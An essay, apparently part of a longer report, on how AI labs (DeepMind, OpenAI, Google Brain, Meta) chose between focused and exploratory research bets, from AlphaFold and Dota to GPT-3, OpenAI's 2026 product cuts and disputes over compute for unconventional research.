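DeepMind started AlphaFold in 2016, soon after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The task was to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which biologists had been trying to do for about 50 years. Some of the people came from the games projects, including Laurent Sifre, who worked on AlphaGo, the first AlphaFold and later Chinchilla.

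The lab's game-playing methods mattered less. The version of AlphaFold that largely solved protein structure prediction in November 2020 used no reinforcement learning. It learned from about 170,000 experimentally determined structures, and its main component used attention, as a transformer does. John Jumper, who led the work, had trained as a theoretical chemist. AlphaFold's median score in the field's blind contest was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

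DeepMind did carry over its way of choosing projects. Hassabis told Fortune that the lab had learned to pick intermediate goals that are ambitious in themselves, and named AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples. Both projects had a clear way to score results and a large team with years to work on them.

DeepMind has since published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which more than three million researchers have used. Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This may be the best scientific return on any bet described here, but its value as a step towards AGI is harder to judge because AlphaFold does only one kind of task.

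### OpenAI follows DeepMind

Hassabis also told Fortune that OpenAI's founders had watched the match against Lee Sedol and wanted "a piece of that action". They had in fact announced OpenAI three months before the match, but they were already thinking about DeepMind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

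The new lab tried many things. In 2016 it released Gym, a standard set of tasks for testing RL, and then Universe, which let an agent use more than a thousand games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. It also worked on image generation, a robot hand and the video game Dota 2.

OpenAI (2024) published some of its leaders' emails from this period in response to a lawsuit by Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. The dispute was about money and control, so OpenAI had little reason to choose emails that flattered its scientific judgement. But the leaders were writing to a donor who wanted to beat DeepMind, so they may have dwelt on their most spectacular projects.

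The emails show how quickly they came to see computing power as essential to progress. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked "key ideas" and that massive clusters of computers were less important. In June 2017 he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". His main example was Dota, where each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores and adding more improved the results. A month later he asked to expand the lab's 600 GPUs to 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. OpenAI later said that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, but its non-profit raised less than about $140 million in all.

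The lab learned to value scale from a game, and at first it wanted to scale up self-play, in which agents improve by competing with copies of themselves. In his update of 12 June 2017, Sutskever described self-play as a key path to AGI. An agent's opponents are always about as good as it is, so it is always challenged, and simple rules can give "something out of nothing".

Two papers that did more to shape OpenAI's future went online the same day. One was Google's paper on the transformer, and the other, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to train a system from people's preferences. Sutskever mentioned neither in his update, where the only item on language was an attempt to get simulated agents to invent a language.

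Seven months later Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path" to AGI in self-play, and that Dota and AlphaGo had validated it. He also listed eight other breakthroughs of the previous five years, but not the transformer.

OpenAI's use of compute matched what its leaders were telling Musk. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second:

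| System | Year | Learned from | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | Books | 1 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Playing Dota 2 against itself | 770 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Mostly web text | 3,640 |

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, after ten months of training, and OpenAI then retired the project. Altman had told Musk in a December 2018 email that the final tournament would be unrestricted, but the system could handle only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. He also wrote that after the tournament the lab would "call model-free RL complete", meaning reinforcement learning in which a system learns what to do without learning to predict its environment.

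### A month on four GPUs

GPT-3 grew out of a very small project at OpenAI, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a variant of the LSTM, an existing kind of network, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports the surprising result that a single unit in the network had learned to track whether a review was favourable, even though the network was trained without labels showing which reviews were positive.

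OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes how researchers found a single unit in a neural network that tracked sentiment. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its 4,096 units, using a small set of labelled sentences. The classifier used surprisingly few of the units and relied mostly on one. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high value, the network wrote positive reviews, and at a low value it wrote negative ones. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the previous best. With 11 labelled examples, it matched an older system that had used 6,920.

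The training took a month on four GPUs, less than 1% of the GPUs OpenAI had that July. Three months after the result came out, Sutskever, a co-author, told Musk that breakthroughs come from models that take seven to ten days to train, though this one had taken longer.

The researchers reported that the network lost track of long documents and struggled with text that didn't resemble reviews. The transformer helped with the first problem because attention can connect distant words directly. GPT-1, a transformer released in June 2018, was trained on about 7,000 books and then adapted to particular tasks. It set records on nine of the 12 tasks that its creators tried. To address the second problem, OpenAI turned to more varied text. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford (2019) described existing systems as "narrow experts" and called for more general ones that could do many tasks.

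OpenAI could have stopped at any of these points having spent very little. It committed to larger runs only after smaller ones had worked, and by 2020 it also had Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curves. Training GPT-3 on the four GPUs of 2017 would have taken well over a century.

Even in December 2018, Altman's update to Musk put Dota and the robot hand first, then reported "fast progress on language" and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. Musk replied that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%." GPT-2 came out seven weeks later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that kids on the internet could do better. Brockman was testifying against Musk, but his account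 is consistent with Musk's email.

### What OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's other big project of these years was a robot hand. Its network practised with a Rubik's Cube in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years, while the researchers kept changing the simulated cube's size, weight and friction so that the real one would be just another variation. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network had to turn them without dropping the cube. In June 2017 Sutskever had said that the lab would manage at least one of three feats of dexterity, including the Rubik's Cube, within six months. OpenAI demonstrated the system in October 2019, and the best version succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on how scrambled the cube was.

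OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, five months after publishing GPT-3. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the team, told an interviewer that robotics lacked data. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself, but he now thought pre-training gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". He still believed in the team's approach and said a robotics company should have continued with it.

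The decision looks sensible given the evidence at the time. GPT-3 had shown steady gains from data that was already plentiful, while each new robot skill took a lot of work. VentureBeat suggests that money was also a factor. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and wanted technology it could sell, and GPT-3 was much closer to a product than a robot hand that usually dropped its cube on hard scrambles.

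### The transformer at Google Brain

Google believed in scale well before OpenAI did. Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* that his team was working on how to scale up neural networks in 2012. Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* credits him with a rule that held for 15 years: "bigger model, more data, better results".

The transformer began as an attempt to improve machine translation. The best translation networks read a sentence in order, which made them slow to train. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing this sequential reading with attention alone. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer contributed much of attention's final form. The eight authors shared credit equally and listed their names in random order.

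Attention in the transformer is a short calculation:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word gets three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives a high score when one word is relevant to another. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large for stable training. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each word's output is the weighted average of the values.

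"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer. Its best model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat all earlier systems at translating English into German. The paper described plans to apply the method to images, audio and video. The transformer has since replaced most other designs for language.

Google also had an early version of the rest of OpenAI's method. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, both then at Google, showed that a network classifies documents better if it first learns from unlabelled text. OpenAI cited their work when it announced GPT-1. Dai later founded Elorian. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that Le left Google in 2026, at the same time as Dean.

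### Why Google was late

Google used the transformer in BERT, a model for understanding text that it published in October 2018 and added to its search engine a year later. But OpenAI introduced its own transformer, GPT-3, in 2020, and in November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, the first mass product in which people talked to such a model directly.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has given two reasons for this. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the transformer paper. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* also quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". He said OpenAI "ran with it".

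The two reasons explain different delays. Luan's explanation better accounts for why Google had no rival to GPT-3 in 2020. Brain's credit market spread Google's chips over many projects, so nobody could easily gather enough for one giant run. Fear of embarrassment can't explain the missing rival, because a lab can train a model without releasing it. Neither can a lack of chips, if Sutskever's estimate of 100,000 GPUs was roughly right.

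By April 2022 Google had largely caught up. Its PaLM model had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and did better than earlier large models on 28 of 29 common language tests. Google had already announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021. Shazeer, who had helped to build it, left that year after Google refused to release a chatbot. So for the last 18 months before ChatGPT, Google was able to build a chatbot but chose not to release one.

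Large companies had reason to be cautious about releasing chatbots, and they had much more to lose than OpenAI. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users taught it to post racist messages. In February 2023 Google's advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Google also had a commercial reason to wait. It got more than 80% of its revenue from advertising in 2021, much of it from links beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question gives users less reason to click on links. This is the innovator's dilemma, in which a company's new product threatens its existing business. It's hard to say how much this reason mattered. Brin didn't mention it in these remarks, but a founder might find it easier to admit to timidity than to protecting profits.

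### One lab instead of two

DeepMind was also slow to turn to language. As late as 2021, David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues argued in the paper "Reward is enough" that maximising reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. DeepMind published its first very large language model, Gopher, that December, a year and a half after GPT-3. It then moved quickly, following with Chinchilla within four months and, in September 2022, describing Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla that learned from human feedback. DeepMind didn't release Sparrow to the public, so two labs with the same owner each had an unreleased chatbot when ChatGPT came out.

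Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023 to form what Pichai called "one focused team", and Dean moved out of management (Fortune, 2023), later serving as chief scientist. Hassabis told Fortune that the labs merged because even Google "didn't have enough compute to have two frontier projects". Their joint model was named Gemini.

The two labs had worked very differently. The newsletter essay *Google* quotes a former senior engineer who said that Dean "let people do their thing", whereas Hassabis's group "felt like an army". Loose organisation alone does not explain what held Google back, because DeepMind had discipline and clear goals but did not build GPT-3 either. Until 2021, DeepMind's goals were mostly about things other than language models.

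In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to Google staff, Pichai credited the merger with accelerating Gemini and mentioned "smarter compute allocation". By November 2025 Gemini 3 led so many tests that OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The merger probably helped, but it's impossible to separate its effect from that of other things Google did, such as spending far more on data centres and paying about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought Shazeer back.

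By pooling everything in Gemini, Google gave up the chance that one of its labs would find something the other had missed. That chance was worth a lot in 2017, but probably much less by 2023, when both labs were scaling up transformers.

### Meta

FAIR did broad, open research and published influential work on image recognition, speech, translation and game playing. Its most widely used product may be PyTorch, software that researchers at many rival labs, including OpenAI, came to use to write their models. Meta gained some goodwill and easier recruitment from PyTorch, but most of the benefit went to people outside the company.

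LeCun was sceptical of his rivals' bet on RL from the start. In talks from 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake, learning from labels was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. This was a better forecast than the ones OpenAI's leaders were giving Musk, since today's models do get most of their knowledge by predicting unlabelled data. But LeCun wanted networks to learn this way from video, and he didn't think predicting text would get far enough. In 2022 he set out his alternative, which became JEPA, in a position paper.

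LeCun's preferences never became company policy. He stopped managing FAIR day to day in 2018, and other people there built language models. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model meant to help scientists write papers. It produced fake references and false facts, and Meta took it down within three days, less than two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In February 2023 a small team, partly based in Paris, published Llama, whose 13-billion-parameter version outscored GPT-3 on most tests.

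Meta then concentrated its bets, creating a generative AI product group in 2023 that built the later Llama models. It also cut some of its other research teams, including one at FAIR that had used a language model to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins. That team's founders left to start a company. Llama's success had been good evidence for the change, which looked right for about a year. But two of the first Llama model's creators had already left to co-found Mistral, a rival in Paris.

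In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed developers. Meta had advertised the model's high ranking on a popular comparison site, but a specially tuned version had earned that ranking, and the version Meta released ranked far lower. Mark Zuckerberg responded by concentrating Meta's research bets further. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. FAIR became one of four groups in the division. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its next frontier model.

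LeCun announced in November that he was leaving Meta. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reports that he had clashed with Meta's leaders over research direction, and that Meta planned to work with his new company, which became AMI Labs.

Execution and staff turnover seem to explain more of Meta's trouble than the breadth of its research or LeCun's doubts about language models. A team at FAIR built the first Llama, and the product group built Llama 4 with more chips than almost anyone else had, but concentrating on the right method wasn't enough to keep Meta at the frontier.

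### Did focus win?

Focus made a difference in scaling language models. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-3 in two years and increased its training compute more than 3,000-fold. Google had the chips, the transformer and an early form of pre-training, but didn't make a comparable commitment in time.

But OpenAI could focus on language models only because it had found them while pursuing other approaches. If it had put all its resources into its leaders' favourite approach in January 2018, it would have scaled up self-play in games and perhaps built a stronger game-playing system than AlphaStar. The language project survived because it cost little, needing only a month on four GPUs. Weitzman's rule favours tests like this, which combine a low cost with a very large possible prize.

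OpenAI also scaled up the transformer, which a rival had invented. A lab that had concentrated on improving LSTMs would have had to abandon them once the transformer appeared. Borrowing from rivals would be harder now. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or design when it released the model in March 2023.

OpenAI later reused some of the work it had dropped. In 2017, its research on simulated robots and Atari games produced PPO, an RL method that limits how far each update can change a system's behaviour. OpenAI used PPO to train the Dota system and the robot hand, and then to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions.

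Learning from human preferences took a similar route. In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score, r, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The system then used RL to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, although a good backflip is hard to define with a formula. Five years later OpenAI applied the method to text, including in ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

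Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, said in 2025 that it had come far too early, because an agent pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward. OpenAI returned to part of Universe's approach in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that also uses websites through a screen, mouse and keyboard but starts with what a language model has learned. By then OpenAI had also begun building a new robotics team, and its first reasoning models, in 2024, had brought large-scale RL back to the centre of its research.

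People also carried knowledge from Dota to language models. Jakub Pachocki led research on the Dota system before leading the development of GPT-4 and becoming OpenAI's chief scientist. It's less clear that the lab needed Dota to learn any of this. PPO came before most of the Dota work, and a lab that had started with language might have learned to run huge experiments there at lower cost. Later work recovered part of the abandoned projects' value, but that doesn't show they were worth their cost.

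Focused bets have also failed. Vicarious, founded in 2010, spent a decade pursuing AGI with brain-inspired models and raised about $250 million. Alphabet bought most of it in 2022 for about $100 million. Vicarious was at least as committed to its approach as OpenAI was to GPT-3, but OpenAI had not chosen its approach in advance.

When Radford's team trained its network on Amazon reviews, OpenAI had about 50 employees and no product, so it had no customers who needed the four GPUs the team used. An established lab has to split its resources between projects like that and serving hundreds of millions of users. By 2026, OpenAI was narrowing its research around the models it sold.

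## Can an established lab keep exploring?

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting in March 2026, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers, while Altman and Chen worked out what else to scale back. The immediate cause was Anthropic's success with businesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

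In 2025, OpenAI launched a video app, a web browser and shopping features and began work on a hardware device. Altman compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups". Staff told the Journal that the strategy was hard to follow and that managers often moved compute between teams at short notice.

Most of these were bets on products. A shopping feature that runs on GPT tests whether people want to shop that way, but it doesn't test another way of building AI, so a lab can close it without narrowing its research.

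### What OpenAI cut

About a week after Simo's speech, OpenAI announced it would close its video app, Sora. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The closure ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* adds that Sora carried copyright and safety risks that OpenAI would want to shed before going public.

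Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, and Kevin Weil, who had led OpenAI for Science, then left OpenAI in April. The company was dissolving OpenAI for Science into its other research teams.

Rumage (2026), in *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, took an inventory of the company's projects in mid-April. Together with Axios' reports, it gives this picture:

| Project | Type | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
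| Sora app | Product | Closed it |
| Video generation in ChatGPT | Product | Decided against it |
| Checkout inside ChatGPT | Product | Closed it |
| Erotica for verified adults | Product | Paused it indefinitely |
| Atlas browser | Product | Planned to merge it into a desktop app |
| Sora's video research | Research | Redirected it to robotics |
| Robot training | Research | Kept it |

OpenAI kept the Sora research team when it closed the app. A spokesperson told Axios that the team would work on "world simulation research to advance robotics", which is close to what LeCun and Fei-Fei Li founded companies to do. The team had been part of the research department while also shipping a consumer app, so closing the app may have given it more time for research. But OpenAI didn't say how many people or chips the team would keep, and the team's leader left within weeks.

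Closing Sora saved little money relative to OpenAI's spending on compute. Rumage reports that one person told the Journal Sora was losing $1 million a day. At that rate, it would lose $365 million in a year, which is less than three days' share of the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to compute for 2026. But chips were scarce, and OpenAI wanted to use Sora's chips for its next language model.

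### The earlier squeeze on research

OpenAI's research had started to narrow before Simo's speech. In February The Irish Times carried a Financial Times investigation that drew on ten current and former employees. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that in the preceding months those who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused. Others received too little to find out whether their ideas worked. That can be worse than a refusal, because the lab pays for the test and may wrongly conclude that the idea failed. One person said that OpenAI had wound down projects unrelated to language models over the past year.

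A former senior employee told the Financial Times that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Such complaints should be discounted somewhat, since any ranking of 300 projects will disappoint the people near the bottom. But Chen's own account is fairly similar. In June he told Latent Space that OpenAI was "really focusing our bets" and that its leaders were directing more of the compute themselves.

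### Why Jerry Tworek left

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and later led the team behind its reasoning models, o1 and o3. He left in January 2026 to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He gave his reasons days later in an interview, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026).

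One reason was how OpenAI had divided its research. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a summary of the interview, he could move between research directions when the lab was small, but later each team had a fixed area. Fixed areas are awkward for continual learning, one of the two subjects he most wanted to work on, because a model that never stops learning doesn't clearly belong to OpenAI's pre-training, RL or post-training group. His other subject, a replacement for the transformer, would change the work of all three groups.

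He also blamed high pay. Highly paid researchers fear losing their jobs or getting a bad performance review, so they choose projects that will show results soon. Leaders have their own reasons for caution. In Business Insider's *OpenAI's recently departed VP of research calls Google's comeback 'OpenAI's fumble'* (2026), he said that every major AI company has to show user growth and pay for its GPUs while competing to have the best model, and that this affects its "appetite for risk".

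Tworek thinks the big labs therefore all follow one recipe, improving the same transformer technology and selling products that most users can't tell apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*). In a second interview, he compared the labs to aircraft manufacturers, whose commercial airliners look alike because economic pressure pushes them all towards the same shape (summarised in Stellar Moments, *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI*, 2026).

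In that interview Tworek also argued for focus, which he thinks explains nearly all of Anthropic's success in coding. He thinks companies are very bad at doing several hard things at once. It's hard to believe both and still expect OpenAI to fund his research. If focus wins markets, a lab that gave a large share of its chips to continual learning would probably lose customers. His complaint makes more sense if it's about the whole industry, in which each lab behaves sensibly and nobody tries anything very different.

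Tworek's own career is the best evidence that an established lab can explore. OpenAI committed to reasoning models after ChatGPT had made the company famous, despite internal doubts. Tworek recalls that o1 was good at puzzles but had little practical use, and that customers really wanted the technology only once o3 could use tools. OpenAI kept funding the work in the meantime. But a reasoning model is an ordinary language model given more RL, so the project could reuse most of what OpenAI had already built, which a new architecture couldn't do.

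### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI didn't respond to Business Insider, but Chen told the Financial Times that "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". He also said that putting research into products strengthens the research by providing faster feedback.

There was also a scientific disagreement. People close to Tworek told the newspaper that he asked for more compute and staff, that leadership refused, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki, the chief scientist. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model architecture was more promising. If so, the refusal doesn't show that OpenAI can't take risks, because a chief scientist has to choose between ideas and will sometimes reject those of excellent researchers.

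In a later podcast interview, Pachocki denied that continual learning is being "ignored" and said, "I think it is what we're working toward," according to the partial transcript in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. He pins his hopes on in-context learning, where a model picks up a new task from the text it is given while its weights stay fixed. That ability was what excited OpenAI about GPT-3, and he expects it to keep improving.

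Tworek wants a model that changes itself when it fails. He and Pachocki are both working on continual learning, so a survey of OpenAI's research topics would list the subject whichever approach the lab took. Pachocki is betting that the present approach will grow into a solution. Tworek is betting against that, and he has since founded Core Automation to test his view.

### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

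The best outside check on Chen's claim about compute is an estimate by Epoch AI, although it covers 2024 and Chen was speaking in 2026. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. These list the year's spending as $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion. It then combined training and research, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

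Epoch AI estimated separately what OpenAI spent on the final runs that produced its released models. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Epoch AI calculated its cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours they ran and the price of a GPU-hour. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Mid-range values, such as 63,000 GPUs for 122 days at $2.12, give about $390 million. For most other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into a cost.

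| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |

The guess about the accounts has only a modest effect on the result. Final runs were about 12% of research and development spending if OpenAI's research compute cost $1 billion that year, and about 8% if it cost $3 billion. The spending figures are less certain, since they include projections for the last three months of 2024 and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Denain and Wu add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them. So experiments probably made up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

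Chen's claim is plausible if he counts everything before a final run as long-term research. But a team that tests every combination of ten data mixtures, ten network shapes and ten training schedules will do 1,000 runs, all of which could train transformers. If 95% of OpenAI's experimental spending went to improving its existing approach, the alternatives would get about 3% of its total compute. Both Chen and the staff who complained to the Financial Times would then be right. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much of its compute goes to work outside language models, but it hasn't.

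### Why unusual projects lose

Established labs have far more chips than any neolab, yet Fortune (2026) reports that they often complain of lacking the capacity for blue-sky research. This is partly because customers want the same chips. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, roughly twice what it spent on serving users. At that ratio, an experiment that uses $10 million of compute may also cost the company about $20 million in sales if customers are waiting for capacity. The loss could be much smaller, since many users pay nothing, but a start-up without customers loses no sales when it runs an experiment.

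Comparison with rivals creates another obstacle. Suppose a lab's main model scores 60 on some test and gains one point a quarter, while a new method scores 40 and gains three. The new method will catch up after 30 months. If the lab ranks its projects every two months, as OpenAI sometimes does, the new method will look worse in the first 14 reviews. A patient research chief could look at how fast each score is rising, but that gets harder when a competitor has just released a better model and the company has to respond by the end of the quarter.

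The tests favour the existing kind of model. Most benchmarks consist of separate questions and don't measure learning from one to the next, so a system whose main strength was improving with practice would gain little from it. Labs can also inflate their scores by training heavily on problems very similar to those in a benchmark. Chen told Latent Space that OpenAI staff call this "benchmaxing".

In December 2025 Chen told Core Memory that a lab can always release a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months, but that this isn't a sustainable way to do research. He said finding the next paradigm would matter much more. Yet OpenAI declared its "code red" over ChatGPT that same month.

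Market pressure affects even a lab's main line of models. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is probably why OpenAI didn't put more time and compute into training GPT-5.

Secrecy should encourage exploration, because a lab can profit for longer from a discovery it keeps to itself, but the protection may not last. OpenAI worked on reasoning for years, but its former research head, Bob McGrew, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the approach spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. Rivals can also train on a model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

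Tworek thinks being first is still very valuable. He compares OpenAI's early lead to leads in semiconductor manufacturing, where some countries that fell behind never caught up. If he is right, labs have more reason to explore than one would expect given how quickly they copy each other.

Secrecy probably does more harm when experiments fail. Chen says that OpenAI's failed bets still produce useful write-ups, but other labs can't learn from them if they stay inside the company. If four labs each spend $50 million on the same dead end, they spend $200 million on a result that one lab could have found for $50 million and shared. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a lab is narrowing its research, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

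High pay can discourage researchers from taking risks. Suppose a researcher expects to earn $3 million over the next few years and has a one-in-five chance of losing it if a project fails. A project with a 10% chance of success then costs the researcher 0.9 × 0.2 × $3 million, or $540,000, in expected pay. To offset that, the lab would have to offer a $5.4 million reward for success. For someone who expects to earn $300,000 at the same odds, a $540,000 reward would be enough.

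This probably matters less for famous researchers. Chen says Meta tried to hire half of his direct reports, and people in that position can survive a bad review. Someone who has already earned several million dollars may also feel freer to take a chance. The Decoder makes a similar point about OpenAI's reported decision to drop a holding period for new employees' shares, since staff who worry less about losing their shares can take on riskier ideas. Junior researchers with a mortgage in San Francisco and no reputation yet have more to lose, and they may well be the ones with unusual ideas.

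### Can success pay for exploration?

A lab that grows quickly can spend more on unusual approaches even as their share of its budget falls. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at a projected $9 billion in 2025, nearly double the year before, and the company's total compute budget has grown even faster since. If 3% of the $50 billion committed for 2026 went to unusual approaches, they would receive $1.5 billion, more than AMI has raised.

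That is a strong argument for staying inside a large lab, if projects get enough of the money. The reports of researchers who got too little compute to test their ideas suggest that they often don't. A new method also now has to look promising next to a much better language model than it would have in 2024.

Investors also paid for more of OpenAI's research in 2024 than customers did. OpenAI's revenue covered little more than half of its compute spending. Investors will wait for returns if they believe in the research, but they can lose that belief before a ten-year project finishes. A company preparing to go public has even more reason to show investors something that works.

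Optimists also argue that focus frees compute for exploration. OpenAI's product cuts freed some chips, but its leaders wanted them for coding tools, business customers and the next language model. In its statements about Sora, the company did not promise the savings to unusual research.

A lab can protect research by setting compute aside before product teams ask for it. In the interview that Chiang transcribed, Pachocki said that OpenAI does this even when another use of the chips would be more efficient in the short run. He also said that OpenAI's long-term research had become less tied to product plans for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Reserving compute is a better safeguard than relying on goodwill, because a project with its own chips doesn't have to keep competing with product teams for them.

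However, Pachocki reserves the compute for the most scalable approaches to general intelligence. An untried method has no scaling curve, so it's at a disadvantage even inside the protected budget. OpenAI would need a second, smaller reserve for such methods. The flexible pools that Chen gives managers could serve this purpose, though the managers run groups organised around the existing approach. With its half-and-half policy, Google DeepMind at least tried to reserve a share for new ideas in advance.

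A lab's freedom to explore also depends on how easily its customers can leave. Tworek thinks they can switch whenever a rival has a better or cheaper model, which would leave little room for research that might fail. But Jenny Xiao, an investor at Leonis Capital and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's advantage has moved from research to the habits of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. If she is right, OpenAI could fall behind on benchmarks for a year without losing most of those users, and spend that year on riskier research.

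Xiao is probably right about people who use ChatGPT for recipes and homework, and Tworek about programmers, many of whom can switch models from a menu. In March 2026 OpenAI chose to focus on programmers and businesses, the customers most likely to notice if it falls behind.

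## Is the present approach enough?

If OpenAI's main models are going to become AGI, the company loses little by concentrating on them, and research on other approaches is mostly insurance. But if the current approach lacks something essential, nobody can build AGI until someone finds it, and other approaches are the obvious place to look.

In the earlier example of a lab choosing between approaches A and B, the benefit of splitting the budget depends heavily on A's chance of being viable. When that chance was 60% and half a budget was nearly as good as a whole one, splitting the budget raised the lab's chance of success by almost ten percentage points. The same split adds less than two points if A's chance is 90%, and more than 17 if it is 30%.

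### What researchers thought in early 2025

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report by 24 senior researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Among respondents, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, a result that the AI researcher Teun van der Weij highlighted and that people still quote.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19%, or about 90 people, in corporate research, so few of them can have seen a frontier lab's unpublished results. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% probably describes only the people who chose to answer about AGI.

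Although The Decoder's headline mentioned language models, the question was about scaling current approaches in general. Someone who expected AGI within ten years from a language model plus one new idea could still have answered "very unlikely" without contradiction. Hassabis, who thinks AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, might well have agreed with the 76%.

Many respondents thought the present approach lacks symbolic AI, an older method. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, and a quarter put the share at three-quarters or more.

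### Games and theorems

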